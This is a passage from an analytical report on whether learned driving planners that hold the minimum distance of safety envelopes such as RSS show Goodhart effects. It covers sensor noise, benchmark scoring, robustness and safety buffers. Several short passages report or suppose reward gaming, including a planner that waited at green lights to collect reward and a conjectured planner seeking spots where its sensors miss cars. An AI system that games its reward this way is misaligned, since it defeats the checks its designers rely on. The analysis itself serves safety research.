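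*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) comes closest to comparing learned and conventional controllers. Its planner, which learns to merge connected vehicles among simulated human drivers, was tested against six other learned planners and model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short plan using a model of how the vehicles move. The CARGO planner had the largest minimum time to collision of all these methods in light, medium and dense traffic.

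Its reward makes this result unsurprising. The headway term grows with the logarithm of the gap ahead, so doubling the gap adds the same amount of reward however large the gap already is. Each vehicle's expected safety cost is also limited to 75, but Teng and colleagues subtract 5 for estimation errors and another 5 as a safety margin, which caps the estimated cost at 65. This cost measures collisions and short times to collision over a whole drive, so it cannot be converted into metres of margin at a merge.

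A merging car can have a large time to collision and still leave a short gap behind it. The safety cost includes the car behind only when the gap between them is closing, and the headway reward counts only the car ahead. A vehicle that enters the lane at the same speed as the traffic could therefore leave very little room behind it without lowering its reward or raising its safety cost. In dense traffic, all the ramp vehicles merged without a collision in only 31% of episodes, compared with 18.67% for the best alternative. Many of the other episodes ended with neither a collision nor a completed merge. Teng and colleagues average the minimum time to collision over all episodes, including those in which a ramp vehicle never took an opening.

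## Whether this is Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A safety envelope relies on such a regularity, because regulators cannot directly observe whether a car is safe enough, so they use the margin as a proxy. But the law usually describes a measure that someone tries to maximize, whereas an envelope only requires the margin not to fall below zero.

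That difference matters less than it seems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper's formal model already includes a threshold, c. A regulator who cannot see the goal G measures a proxy M instead and permits every state in which M is at least c. If M is the margin and c is zero, the regulator's rule is a safety envelope.

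On the road, the planner then makes a second selection by choosing the permitted state that earns the most reward. If short gaps earn more, this selection pushes M down towards c, whereas in the familiar examples of Goodhart's law, selection pushes the measure up. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which fit this situation to different degrees.

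### Ten gaps and a noisy sensor

The regressional variant arises because a measurement is the true value plus an error, so anything selected for a good measurement probably also had an error in its favor. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

RSS with cautious braking assumptions requires a car merging at 25 m/s into traffic at 30 m/s to have about 96 m to the car behind. Suppose ten gaps come past, each truly 94 m long, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m. A gap wrongly passes if it is overestimated by at least 2 m, which happens 16% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten gaps are rejected is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%. At least one therefore passes about 82% of the time, and a planner looking for the first permitted gap takes it.

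Although the sensor is unbiased, its readings of the accepted gaps average about 97 m, which is 3 m more than the true average.

All ten gaps in this calculation are the same length, so a preference for short gaps does not affect the result. The planner is exposed because it accepts readings right at the limit. If it required a reading of 100 m, it would accept one of the ten gaps only 1.3% of the time.

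The effect also depends on the other gaps available. If half the gaps in a long stream are 94 m and half are 120 m, about 14% of those the planner accepts are too short. If nine in ten are 94 m, this rises to 59%. Selection therefore does the most harm in dense traffic, where most gaps are slightly too short.

Real errors are not fully independent. A badly calibrated sensor may overestimate all ten gaps by the same amount, and then the chance of a wrong acceptance stays at 16%. Checking a gap again can help, because a gap that passed by luck will probably fail the next check, and the car may still have time to turn back. But a planner that waits beside a single 94 m gap and measures it ten times has the same 82% chance of a false pass if the errors are independent.

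The strength of the Goodhart effect also depends on the shape of the error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is weak when errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the effect can be strong, meaning that among the highest measurements, the true value tends to fall as the measurement rises.

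A sensor that fails to detect a car could produce errors of this sort. Suppose this happens in 1% of the 94 m gaps and the reading is then 150 m. Waiting for a reading of 100 m no longer gives much protection, because the chance of at least one such error in ten gaps is almost 10%. A planner that preferred the longest reading would pick the gap with the missed car. Gross errors are therefore a danger to cautious planners as well as to those that accept gaps at the limit.

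### When every car is at the limit

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimisation moves a system into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this problem doesn't arise among typical outcomes, but optimising too hard pushes the system outside the typical range. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The measure may rest on a simplified model that was accurate only for the cases its makers observed, or the system may behave differently beyond some point.

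Suppose a regulator approves a distance rule because cars that obey it rarely crash. Those cars spend 2% of their time within two metres of the limit, where the risk per hour is 50 times the risk elsewhere, so their overall risk is about twice the risk elsewhere. If every car always drove within two metres of the limit, the overall risk would be about 25 times what the regulator had observed, even though no car had broken the rule. The numbers are invented, but any rule judged by its record in traffic with varied gaps has this weakness.

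RSS is less exposed because its minimum distances are derived mathematically rather than from crash records. Its proof covers a road where every car follows at exactly the minimum distance, as long as its assumptions about braking and response hold. But someone still has to choose the values in the formula, and data from ordinary traffic may not describe such a road.

In the RSS paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that reasonable measurement errors will seldom be dangerous because comfort keeps the car far from the limit. This claim depends on typical driving, and a planner that settles at the limit removes its basis while still obeying the formula exactly. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law fits this claim better than anything else in the paper.

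Dense columns of cars might also behave in a way the formula does not cover. RSS assumes that the car ahead slows no faster than its brakes allow, but a car that hits something stops in a much shorter distance. When gaps vary, some of the drivers behind have room to spare and any of them may end the chain of collisions, whereas no driver has that room in a column at zero margin. This is conjecture, and the size of the effect would depend on speeds and on how often the first collision happens.

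### Causal and adversarial variants

The causal variant occurs when intervening on a measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length produces long answers that are no better.

Following distance may work similarly. Attentive human drivers probably keep longer gaps and also look further ahead and brake earlier, so part of the link between long gaps and few crashes comes from attention. A filter can impose the gap without supplying the attention. The comparison is imperfect, because distance also prevents crashes directly by giving a driver time to brake.

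Planners A and B from the earlier example both follow at 39.1 m, but B does so only because the filter keeps clipping its acceleration. A regulator who judged the two planners by their gaps would rate them equally, although only B runs into its leader when the filter fails. The gap is no longer a good measure of how well the planner drives, because of the clipping. A planner that chooses to drive at the limit need not have this fault.

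In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals undermines the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. To do anything comparable, a planner would have to affect the envelope's inputs. If the sensors in a training simulator sometimes missed cars, training might favour positions from which the sensors miss more of them, because the filter would then permit more actions. Trial and reward could produce this without any intention to deceive. Hegde and Bouroche's merging simulator used perfect measurements, so this could not have happened there, and the idea remains conjecture for driving planners.

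### What the reinforcement-learning theorem covers

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that maximises a proxy reward in place of the true one. They generated small artificial problems, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and drew pairs of true and proxy rewards for each. They then optimised the proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward. The true reward rose at first and later fell, by any amount, in 19.3% of their experiments.

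Like the proof of the Boundary Optimality theorem, their explanation uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a reward corresponds to a direction through it. While a learner is inside the shape, moving towards a higher proxy reward also raises the true reward, provided the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the learner reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the true reward may then fall while the proxy keeps rising.

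In a simplified example, the proxy reward is progress plus half of safety, and the true reward is progress plus safety. Early in training, progress and safety can improve together. Once the learner reaches a boundary where each further unit of progress reduces safety by 1.5 units, gaining one raises the proxy by 0.25 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove a stopping rule. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, the learner should stop once the gain in proxy reward, per unit of change in the occupancy measure, falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. For an optimiser with steadily diminishing gains, the rule gives the best worst-case result among the policies the optimiser passes through. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

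None of this shows that a planner will settle at the minimum distances of a safety envelope. The faces and corners in the proof are limits on what any policy can achieve in the environment, and they don't correspond to fixed distances on the road. For example, a deterministic planner is at a corner of the shape whether it always keeps 60 m of margin or none.

The theorem does apply to the reward that a planner maximises above the envelope. The learner optimises that reward among the policies that a fixed filter allows. If the reward omits some benefit of spare room, further training may improve the measured reward while making the driving worse. This can happen only if the reward is a poor proxy for good driving, whether or not the envelope is a poor proxy for safety. The 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often it happens on roads, because Karwowski and colleagues drew their rewards at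 random.

### Pass/fail terms in driving benchmarks

Researchers now train some planners directly on benchmark scores, several of which include safety thresholds. These benchmarks are a natural place to check whether planners settle just past a threshold when nothing rewards them for going further.

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores a four-second plan. A controller steers a simulated car along the plan while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded motion. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner cannot revise its plan, so this is not a closed-loop test. The nuPlan benchmark can run in closed loop, with other vehicles that either follow their recorded motion or react to the simulated car.

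The NAVSIM score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

where NC penalises at-fault collisions, DAC penalises leaving the road, EP measures progress and C measures comfort. The TTC term is zero if a constant-velocity projection leads to a collision within one second at any point along the plan, as *Centaur* (2025) describes it, and one otherwise. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that a single violation is enough to lose the whole term.

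As an envelope, this threshold is far looser than RSS. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, a time to collision of one second is a gap of 5 m, whereas RSS with cautious parameters requires 96 m. At equal speeds, the threshold sets no minimum gap. Failing the test also does not prohibit a plan, but only lowers its score by at most five twelfths of a point on a scale from zero to one.

Other designers set different thresholds. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* penalises times to collision below 4 s and cites a range of 1.5 to 5 s for such thresholds. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that range corresponds to gaps of 7.5 to 25 m. A planner that stays just above one designer's threshold could therefore be well below another's.

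Some planners fail the time-to-collision term in some scenes instead of always stopping short of its threshold. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that generates candidate plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) lists PDM-Closed's published NAVSIM results as 99.9 for progress and 89.9 for time to collision, compared with 87.5 and 100 for human drivers. PDM-Closed therefore made more progress than the human drivers but crossed the threshold in about a tenth of scenes. Wrong predictions about other cars may explain some of these failures. PDM-Closed also was not trained by reward, so the result is only an analogy for planners that were.

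*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on trained planners, comparing them before and after optimisation on such scores. The paper stresses that a pass/fail term gives the same credit to every plan that passes. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of the 800 candidate plans from one planner, DiffusionDrive v2, tied for the highest score. As with a distance check, any incentive to move towards the threshold has to come from another part of the reward, such as progress.

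The comfort term, which limits acceleration, jerk and turning, shows that planners can stay well away from a threshold. Only 0.14% of plans failed it. On the difficult scenes, DiffusionDrive v2, which learned partly by reward, used on average about a third of the permitted range even on the most demanding measure. It did not cluster near the limits, although the tracking controller smooths the planned motion before NAVSIM scores it.

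Another planner, Plan-R1, moved towards the comfort limit but stayed well below it. Reward training raised its average peak longitudinal jerk from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in nuPlan with replayed traffic, and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ with reacting traffic. NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³. The pass rate for comfort barely changed, so the rougher driving had little effect on the score.

Zhu and colleagues report pass rates for time to collision. In replayed traffic, Plan-R1's rate was 90.1% before reward training and 90.2% afterwards. In reacting traffic, it rose from 88.8% to 90.2%. Neither change was statistically well supported. A pass rate cannot show whether values cluster just above the threshold, because a planner's time to collision could fall from four seconds to just over one second without changing the rate.

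There appears to be no direct evidence that reward-trained planners cluster just above a time-to-collision threshold. A convincing test would plot the distribution of time to collision across all steps, before and after training on the score. If planners cluster, a new peak would appear just above the threshold after training.

Designers nonetheless treat the loss of information as a problem. *RefineDrive* (2026) argues that a binary test cannot distinguish between acceptable plans with different safety margins, and adds a continuous safety score to its reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) instead reward a planner for completing its route, and multiply that reward by penalty factors that stay at one while their conditions hold. They designed the reward to have the same optimum as the benchmark's metric, so any distinction that the metric ignores may also be absent from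 training. But the total reward for a route is fixed, so a car that completes it without penalty cannot increase that total by following another car closely.

Zhu and colleagues did find a different kind of Goodhart effect. They ran planners in closed loop on 288 difficult scenes, either with a tracking controller or by moving the car directly to its planned positions. Reward training raised the average score of a planner called Qwen-Drive from 0.697 to 0.834 with the controller, but lowered it from 0.787 to 0.398 without it. The pass rate for time to collision rose from 93% to 98% with the controller and fell from 96% to 74% without it. The scores of both versions of ReCogDrive also rose with the controller and fell without it, while NoRD, also trained by reward, improved in both settings. A better score under one method of execution therefore did not guarantee better driving under the other,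 which resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

### Obeying a rule or gaming it

One objection to invoking Goodhart's law is that the planner obeys its rule by avoiding the gaps the envelope forbids. It has not falsified a measurement or found a loophole, and RSS guarantees safety at zero margin under its assumptions. If regulators think 39 m is too close, they can require 45 m. Treating a permitted distance as misconduct would hold developers to an unwritten rule that they could not test against or prove they had met.

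Jaeger and colleagues found a planner that did exploit its reward. Trained with an older reward design, it sometimes waited at green traffic lights. It received reward for standing still at red, so it got more by waiting for the next red light than by driving on. Nobody wanted that behaviour, whereas a short following distance may be exactly what road authorities want.

Short gaps also have real value. At 30 m/s, a lane of five-metre cars with 39 m gaps carries about 2,450 vehicles an hour. With another 20 m between cars, it carries about 1,690, or 31% fewer. A planner that leaves unnecessary room delays other people, and the RSS paper itself warns against overly defensive driving.

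This objection succeeds if the rule's authors expect cars to drive at the safe distance for hours. It is much weaker if the distance is a minimum meant for emergencies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* defines its safe distance as the critical spacing at which a follower can still avoid a collision if the leader brakes as hard as possible. This is the limit beyond which a crash becomes unavoidable under its assumptions, not the room a car should normally keep for sensor errors, worn brakes or a comfortable response.

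Some designers specify the distance at which the car should normally drive separately from the distance it must avoid. The reward in *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) favours a headway of one second plus a minimum spacing, and adds a separate penalty of up to 50 as the gap approaches a collision. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) bases its headway reward on recorded human driving, so the most common human headways earn the most and very short or very long ones earn less.

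The objection holds for SECRM-2D. Its designers rewarded the minimum gap on purpose, so cars that settle there are behaving as intended, and any criticism should concern whether the chosen gap is adequate. RSS is different, because a planner that settled at zero margin would obey the rule but undermine the RSS paper's reasoning about measurement errors. Goodhart's law describes that outcome reasonably well, even though the planner hasn't gamed anything.

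The capacity argument does not require the operating point to equal the floor. With a floor of 39 m and an operating point of 45 m, the lane in the example carries 2,160 vehicles an hour, 12% fewer than it would at the floor. It is up to regulators and developers to decide whether six metres of spare room is worth that loss. If nobody decides, the planner's reward can determine the distance by accident.

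## What driving at the limit costs in robustness

A planner that keeps exactly the safe distance relies on every number used to calculate that distance being right. For two cars at 30 m/s, the cautious RSS parameters give a safe distance of 79.1 m. The table shows how much more room the follower would need if one of those numbers were wrong. The last column assumes that the rest of the RSS worst case also happens.

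| Difference from the assumptions | Distance needed (m) | Shortfall at zero margin (m) | Speed at impact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader drives at 29 m/s but the sensors read 30 | 82.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Response takes 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s | 83.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Leader brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 | 85.4 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Follower brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead of 4 | 96.3 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| All four together | 110.7 | 31.6 | 14.9 |

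The follower's own brakes matter most. If they lose an eighth of their force, the car has 17 m too little room to stop and hits a stationary leader at about 40 km/h. A planner with 20 m of margin could absorb any one of the four errors, but not all four together.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists ordinary conditions that can weaken a car's braking: overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, worn tread, and bends, where the tyres use part of their grip for turning. A 5% descent also reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the required distance from 79 to 92 m.

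SECRM-2D's 5 m gap leaves much less room for such errors. It assumes that both vehicles can brake equally hard and that the reaction time is 0.1 s. If the real delay is 0.3 s, the same rule requires 11 m. The same extra 0.2 s would lengthen the 79 m distance by 9 m, or only 12%.

However, a collision from a 5 m gap would be milder. If both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the follower starts 0.3 s late, they collide at a relative speed of only 1.8 m/s, because they slow down almost together. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes at 6 m/s², starting 0.1 s late, the relative speed is 4.5 m/s. Both cars would still be moving fast, so even a light impact could cause a loss of control.

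### Noisy measurements

If a planner holds its measured gap at exactly the safe distance, and its range sensor is as likely to read too long as too short, the true gap is below the safe distance half the time. If the errors are normally distributed, staying two standard deviations further back reduces this to about 2%. With a standard deviation of 1 m, that takes only 2 m of margin.

Errors in the leader's speed can matter more than errors in range. In the 79 m example, a one-standard-deviation error of 0.5 m/s in that speed changes the computed distance by about 1.9 m. Combined with 1 m of independent range noise, this gives a standard deviation of 2.1 m in the margin. A buffer of two standard deviations is then 4.3 m, or 0.14 s of headway. A planner choosing among merging gaps needs a larger buffer, because it tends to pick gaps that its sensors have overestimated.

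No margin of this kind removes the risk entirely. Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of badly wrong readings always has some probability. Taking more readings would lower that probability, but they doubt a car can take enough in the time available to reduce the failure rate to one in a billion per hour.

### Breaches and crashes

A breach means the true gap is below the safe distance. It leads to a crash only if the leader also brakes nearly as hard as the rule assumes.

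The follower whose brakes deliver 3.5 m/s² is 17 m short of the distance it needs. If it accelerates during its response time, it hits the leader only if the leader brakes to a standstill at more than 6.1 m/s². If it holds its speed, that threshold rises to 7.0 m/s². Most braking is far gentler, and the 1.5 m/s² limit in Li and colleagues' cruise controller covers typical city driving.

Smaller breaches also have less severe consequences. If range noise leaves the car 1 m short of the minimum distance and every other assumption holds, the car hits at 2.8 m/s in the full worst case.

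Dehler and colleagues recorded at least ten changes into RSS's dangerous state in eight real test drives, and report no collisions. They had lengthened the assumed response time to provoke such events, and used a second vehicle to cause some of them. The drives are therefore weak evidence of how often breaches happen in normal traffic, but they show that a car can breach RSS repeatedly without crashing.

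A planner's margin still affects its crash rate. Suppose a leader brakes hard enough to turn a breach into a crash once every 100,000 km. A planner in breach half the time would then crash about once every 200,000 km, and one in breach 2% of the time would crash about once every 5 million km. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that breaches and hard braking are independent. In practice the two probably occur together more often than by chance, since heavy rain can both weaken the follower's brakes and cause sudden stops ahead.

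### The slack in RSS

One defence of driving at the limit is that RSS already contains plenty of slack. The formula assumes that the follower is accelerating when the leader brakes. A follower holding its speed needs 71 m instead of 79 m, so it has 8 m to spare at zero margin. Sidorenko and colleagues argue more generally that a designer who knows how the follower's controller behaves during the response time can justify a shorter distance than RSS requires.

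The braking assumption provides far more slack. A car with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² may be able to brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road. It would then need a gap of only 19 m, leaving 60 m of unused room at the RSS limit.

Human drivers also often follow more closely than this, as the RSS paper acknowledges. At 30 m/s, a driver two seconds behind the car ahead is 19 m closer than the cautious RSS limit allows, and a driver one second behind is 49 m closer. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) tests a learned planner in a simulator where the other drivers keep a gap of 1.6 s plus 2 m, or 50 m at 30 m/s.

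None of these figures is a measured distribution of human gaps. Sidorenko and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that look for reasonable RSS parameters in real traffic data, one of them on German motorways. Such data could show how often human drivers breach a given envelope. But a human driver may be able to follow closely because they can see past the car ahead and brake before it does. A planner that reacts only to the car ahead would lack that advantage at the same distance.

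A planner that accelerates whenever the filter allows it will sometimes be accelerating when the leader brakes, and it then needs the 8 m that would be slack for a follower holding a steady speed. Brakes also take time to reach full force. Sidorenko and colleagues include this time, 0.4 s in one example, in the response time. If the half-second response time in the 79 m calculation leaves it out, the car may need up to 12 m more if it holds its speed while the brakes build up, or up to 19 m more if it is still accelerating.

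On a slippery road, the required distance depends on whether both cars lose grip. If neither can brake harder than 2.9 m/s², the distance is 26 m, because the leader also takes a long way to stop. If only the follower is limited to 2.9 m/s² and the leader still brakes at 8 m/s², the distance is 125 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this could happen in snow: the leader brakes on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

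RSS assumes that the leader brakes as a reasonable human driver would, not as hard as a race car can, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) explains, so a leader could brake harder than the rule assumes. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), according to Koopman and colleagues, but some on public roads probably can. A leader that hits a fallen boulder would stop even faster.

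Better knowledge of the road could remove much of the remaining excess distance. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with its own safe distance, so that cars on a dry summer road need not allow for ice. In their example, two cars travel at 25 m/s, and the safe distance ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m. If the lead car can brake at up to 1 g, the follower needs 100 m when its guaranteed braking is only 0.3 g, but 41 m when it is 0.6 g.

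A planner that normally keeps a distance of 100 m would do so in either category. A planner that drives at the limit would move 60 m closer when the system switched to the better category, and would be 60 m too close if the system had misjudged the road. The more precisely an envelope fits the conditions, the more a planner at its limit depends on the system identifying those conditions correctly.

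### Tests with noise, delay and low grip

Kamran and colleagues come closest to measuring how much robustness a planner loses by driving at the limit. They trained a planner to merge and cross at simulated junctions where obstacles hid some of the traffic. Every 0.3 s, the planner chose to raise, lower or keep its acceleration. A safety filter then checked whether the car could still stop at least half a metre before the conflict zone, or leave it with at least half a second to spare.

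The filter made this check under worst-case assumptions. It assumed a hidden vehicle was approaching at top speed from the nearest point the planner's car could not see. For visible vehicles, it allowed for errors of three standard deviations in distance and speed. If the planner's choice failed the check, the filter replaced it with an emergency manoeuvre.

The planner received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 for any choice the filter rejected. It learned the distribution of possible returns for each action instead of just the average, so after training the researchers could make it more or less cautious by changing how much weight it gave to bad outcomes.

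They compared it with an ordinary deep Q-network, which learns only average returns, and with a hand-written policy that always took the fastest action the filter allowed. The hand-written policy shows what happens when a car always drives at the limit its filter sets.

The table shows average crossing times and interference for two of the paper's three tabulated settings. Interference is the sum of the squared emergency jerks per episode, so one violent correction counts for more than several mild ones. The noise figure is the standard deviation of the distance error before it is scaled to grow with distance.

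| Policy | Time, no noise (s) | Interference, no noise | Time, 2 m noise (s) | Interference, 2 m noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional learner, fastest setting | 9.8 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 43.1 |
| Distributional learner, most comfortable setting | 11.7 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 25.5 |
| Deep Q-network | 20.0 | 10.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 |
| Fastest permitted action | 7.7 | 83.6 | 7.8 | 92.3 |

Kamran and colleagues report that the distributional learner needed 83% less interference than the hand-written policy. Across the three settings, the reduction was 72% to 88% for the learner's most comfortable version and 53% to 70% for its fastest. They describe the increase in crossing time as slight, but the most comfortable version took 43% to 57% longer than the hand-written policy. Using all the permitted freedom therefore saved several seconds per crossing but caused much more emergency intervention, even with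 perfect measurements.

The researchers also conclude that the learner still drives reliably at twice its training noise, which was 1 m in distance and 2 m/s in speed. None of the policies collided in the evaluations. But the simulator never produced an error larger than three standard deviations, the same limit the filter allowed for. If the filter's allowance grew with the test noise, no error could have exceeded it, and the lack of collisions would follow from the design. The researchers do not say whether the allowance grew. The results are therefore better evidence of how often and how strongly the filter had to intervene than of safety when its assumptions fail.

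Noise reduced the learner's advantage. In the table, interference at the learner's most comfortable setting more than doubled, while interference for the hand-written policy rose by only a tenth from a much higher starting point. In further tests with up to 5 m of noise, the learner needed more interference as the noise grew, though a more cautious setting reduced it.

Dehler and colleagues measured the delay in their driving software's response but did not compare planners with different margins. Moving trajectory planning from the car to a remote server raised the 99th-percentile response time in simulation from 0.319 to 0.450 s. In the 79 m example, this would add about 6 m to the required distance. They use the 99th percentile as the response time because delays have a long tail, accepting that about one cycle in a hundred will take longer. At ten cycles a second, this happens once every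 ten seconds on average, although the next cycle follows only 0.1 s later.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to steer around a stationary obstacle and return to their lane on a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3. A learned safety constraint covered both the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability, with no separate filter. One version penalised only states that were already unsafe, while another also penalised states from which the car might soon become unsafe.

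Neither version hit the obstacle in simulation, but the first, which drove closer to the safety limit, reached its goal in only 70% of runs, while the second reached it in all of them. To reach the goal, the car also had to stay on the road and avoid turning too far off course. On a scale where zero is the safety limit and negative values are safe, the first version's closest approach averaged −0.001 and the second's −0.019.

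This fits the idea that driving at the limit leaves too little room to recover, but it doesn't prove it. The two versions differed in what they learned as well as in their margins, and the margins were measured on the same scale used to train the second version. Jiang and colleagues also drove a real car on a slippery test surface, but only with the second version and a conventional controller, so that test does not show how a learned planner at the limit would perform.

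### Repeated corrections and the traffic behind

Sensor noise can trigger many corrections even when the car is never close to crashing. Suppose a filter checks the gap ten times a second, with independent, normally distributed errors. A car whose true margin is zero fails half the checks, or five a second. With a margin of two standard deviations of the error, it fails about once every four seconds. With three, it fails about once every 74 seconds, and with four, about once every 53 minutes. A comfortable ride may therefore require more margin than one would expect from the 2% breach rate.

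Smoothing the measurements would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to real changes. In the 79 m example, each extra 0.1 s of delay adds almost 5 m to the minimum distance. The filter's corrections can also push the car back from the limit, because the filter brakes when a reading is too short but does not accelerate when one is too long. If the planner keeps closing the gap, the car would then alternate between approaching the limit and braking.

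Kamran and colleagues found this kind of discomfort in their simulations. Their planners were limited to a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 1.5 m/s³, while emergency manoeuvres reached 5 m/s³. The policy that always took the fastest permitted action had the widest spread of jerk. They note that a filter that braked only at the last moment, at 10 m/s², would intervene less often, but each intervention would be unpleasant. A low number of interventions therefore does not show that a ride is comfortable.

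Corrections can also affect the cars behind. If the leader slows from 30 to 29 m/s, a follower still at 30 m/s needs 3.7 m more distance. If the follower had no margin, RSS requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time. If its brakes also take half a second to release, it loses at least 2 m/s, twice as much as the leader did. With 5 m of margin, it could slow down at 0.5 m/s² without breaching the limit.

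If the car behind is also at its limit, it must respond to a larger slowdown than the first follower did. A column of such cars could amplify a small change in speed into heavy braking further back. This is conjecture, and the effect would depend on how the cars' controllers handle small breaches. *Vision Zero* expects most human drivers to accept mild interventions from an RSS-based assistance system, but gentler braking takes longer to stop a car, so the filter would have to start braking further from the leader.

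### A precedent from linear programming

Optimisation researchers have studied the same weakness in much simpler problems. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Its best solution usually lies exactly at several of these limits, so a slight change in the data may cause the solution to violate them.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how small changes in the data affect solutions to 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard collection. They solved each problem as given, then randomly changed the coefficients that looked like measured quantities by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original solution then broke at least one constraint by more than half of its required value. In a problem called PILOT4, the worst possible change of that size broke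 one constraint by 450%. They summarise the study in a survey, *Robust optimization* (2002).

They then calculated robust solutions, which have to satisfy the constraints for every value of the data within a chosen range. Protecting the NETLIB solutions against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. Robustness worsened the objective more in an antenna design problem, where the aim was to keep unwanted sensitivity low. The ordinary design gave 0.018 without manufacturing errors, but between 97 and 536 with errors of 0.1%. A robust design gave 0.065 with or without those errors.

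RSS is already robust to some uncertainties because its minimum distance allows for any leader braking up to 8 m/s² and any follower acceleration up to 2 m/s². A planner that keeps only this minimum distance has no margin for errors that the formula leaves out, such as wrong sensor readings and brakes that perform worse than guaranteed.

Those errors have much smaller effects than in PILOT4. There, an error of 0.01% can break a constraint with a required value of about 23 by 450%. For that to happen, the constraint must contain terms that add up to about a million in size and almost cancel out. The RSS formula has no such extreme cancellation, and an error of 0.01% in the leader's speed changes the safe distance by about one centimetre. The linear programs show why an optimal solution at a constraint can be fragile, but finding out how fragile a driving planner is requires calculations and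 tests on driving.

The effect of a larger safety gap also depends on how many cars keep it. Adding 4.3 m to cover two standard deviations of sensor noise delays a single car once, by 0.14 s. If every car in a full lane adds 4.3 m to its 79 m gap, the lane's capacity falls by about 5%, assuming five-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s.

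## Design choices that change where the planner settles

A planner that drives at the minimum distance has no room for errors that the safe-distance formula leaves out. Engineers can give it more room by changing the minimum distance, the reward or the way the planner trains. Such a change may produce larger margins or only fewer corrections, and most studies measure the corrections. Counting corrections can miss a lack of margin, because a planner that holds exactly the minimum distance, like Planner A in the earlier comparison, never needs a correction.

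### Buffers and tighter constraints

The simplest change is to add a buffer, so that the filter enforces the safe distance plus a few metres. Building the same buffer into a learner's constraint is called constraint tightening. A planner that would have settled at the original safe distance then settles at the new limit, which leaves a margin equal to the buffer.

A buffer does not remove the planner's incentive to follow more closely. In the toy case with k = 25, the planner gains 0.0060 of reward per second for each metre taken off the 79 m minimum. With a 6.4 m buffer it would gain 0.0066, because it would be further from the 50 m gap that its reward favours.

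An engineer can size the buffer from an estimate of the errors it must cover. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the 79 m example, sensor noise gave the margin a standard deviation of about 2.1 m. The engineer can put known shifts, such as a longer delay or weaker brakes, directly into the formula. The table assumes normal errors and a lane full of five-metre cars at 30 m/s.

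| Errors covered | Buffer (m) | Chance that the true gap is too short | Loss of lane capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Noise, two standard deviations | 4.3 | 2.3% | 5% |
| Noise, three standard deviations | 6.4 | 0.13% | 7% |
| The same, plus 0.1 s of extra delay | 11.1 | 0.13% | 12% |
| The same, plus brakes at 3.5 instead of 4 m/s² | 28.4 | 0.13% | 25% |

Covering sensor noise reduces the lane's capacity fairly little, but covering worn brakes as well reduces it by a quarter. A fleet operator might do better to measure its cars' braking regularly than to leave room for the worst case.

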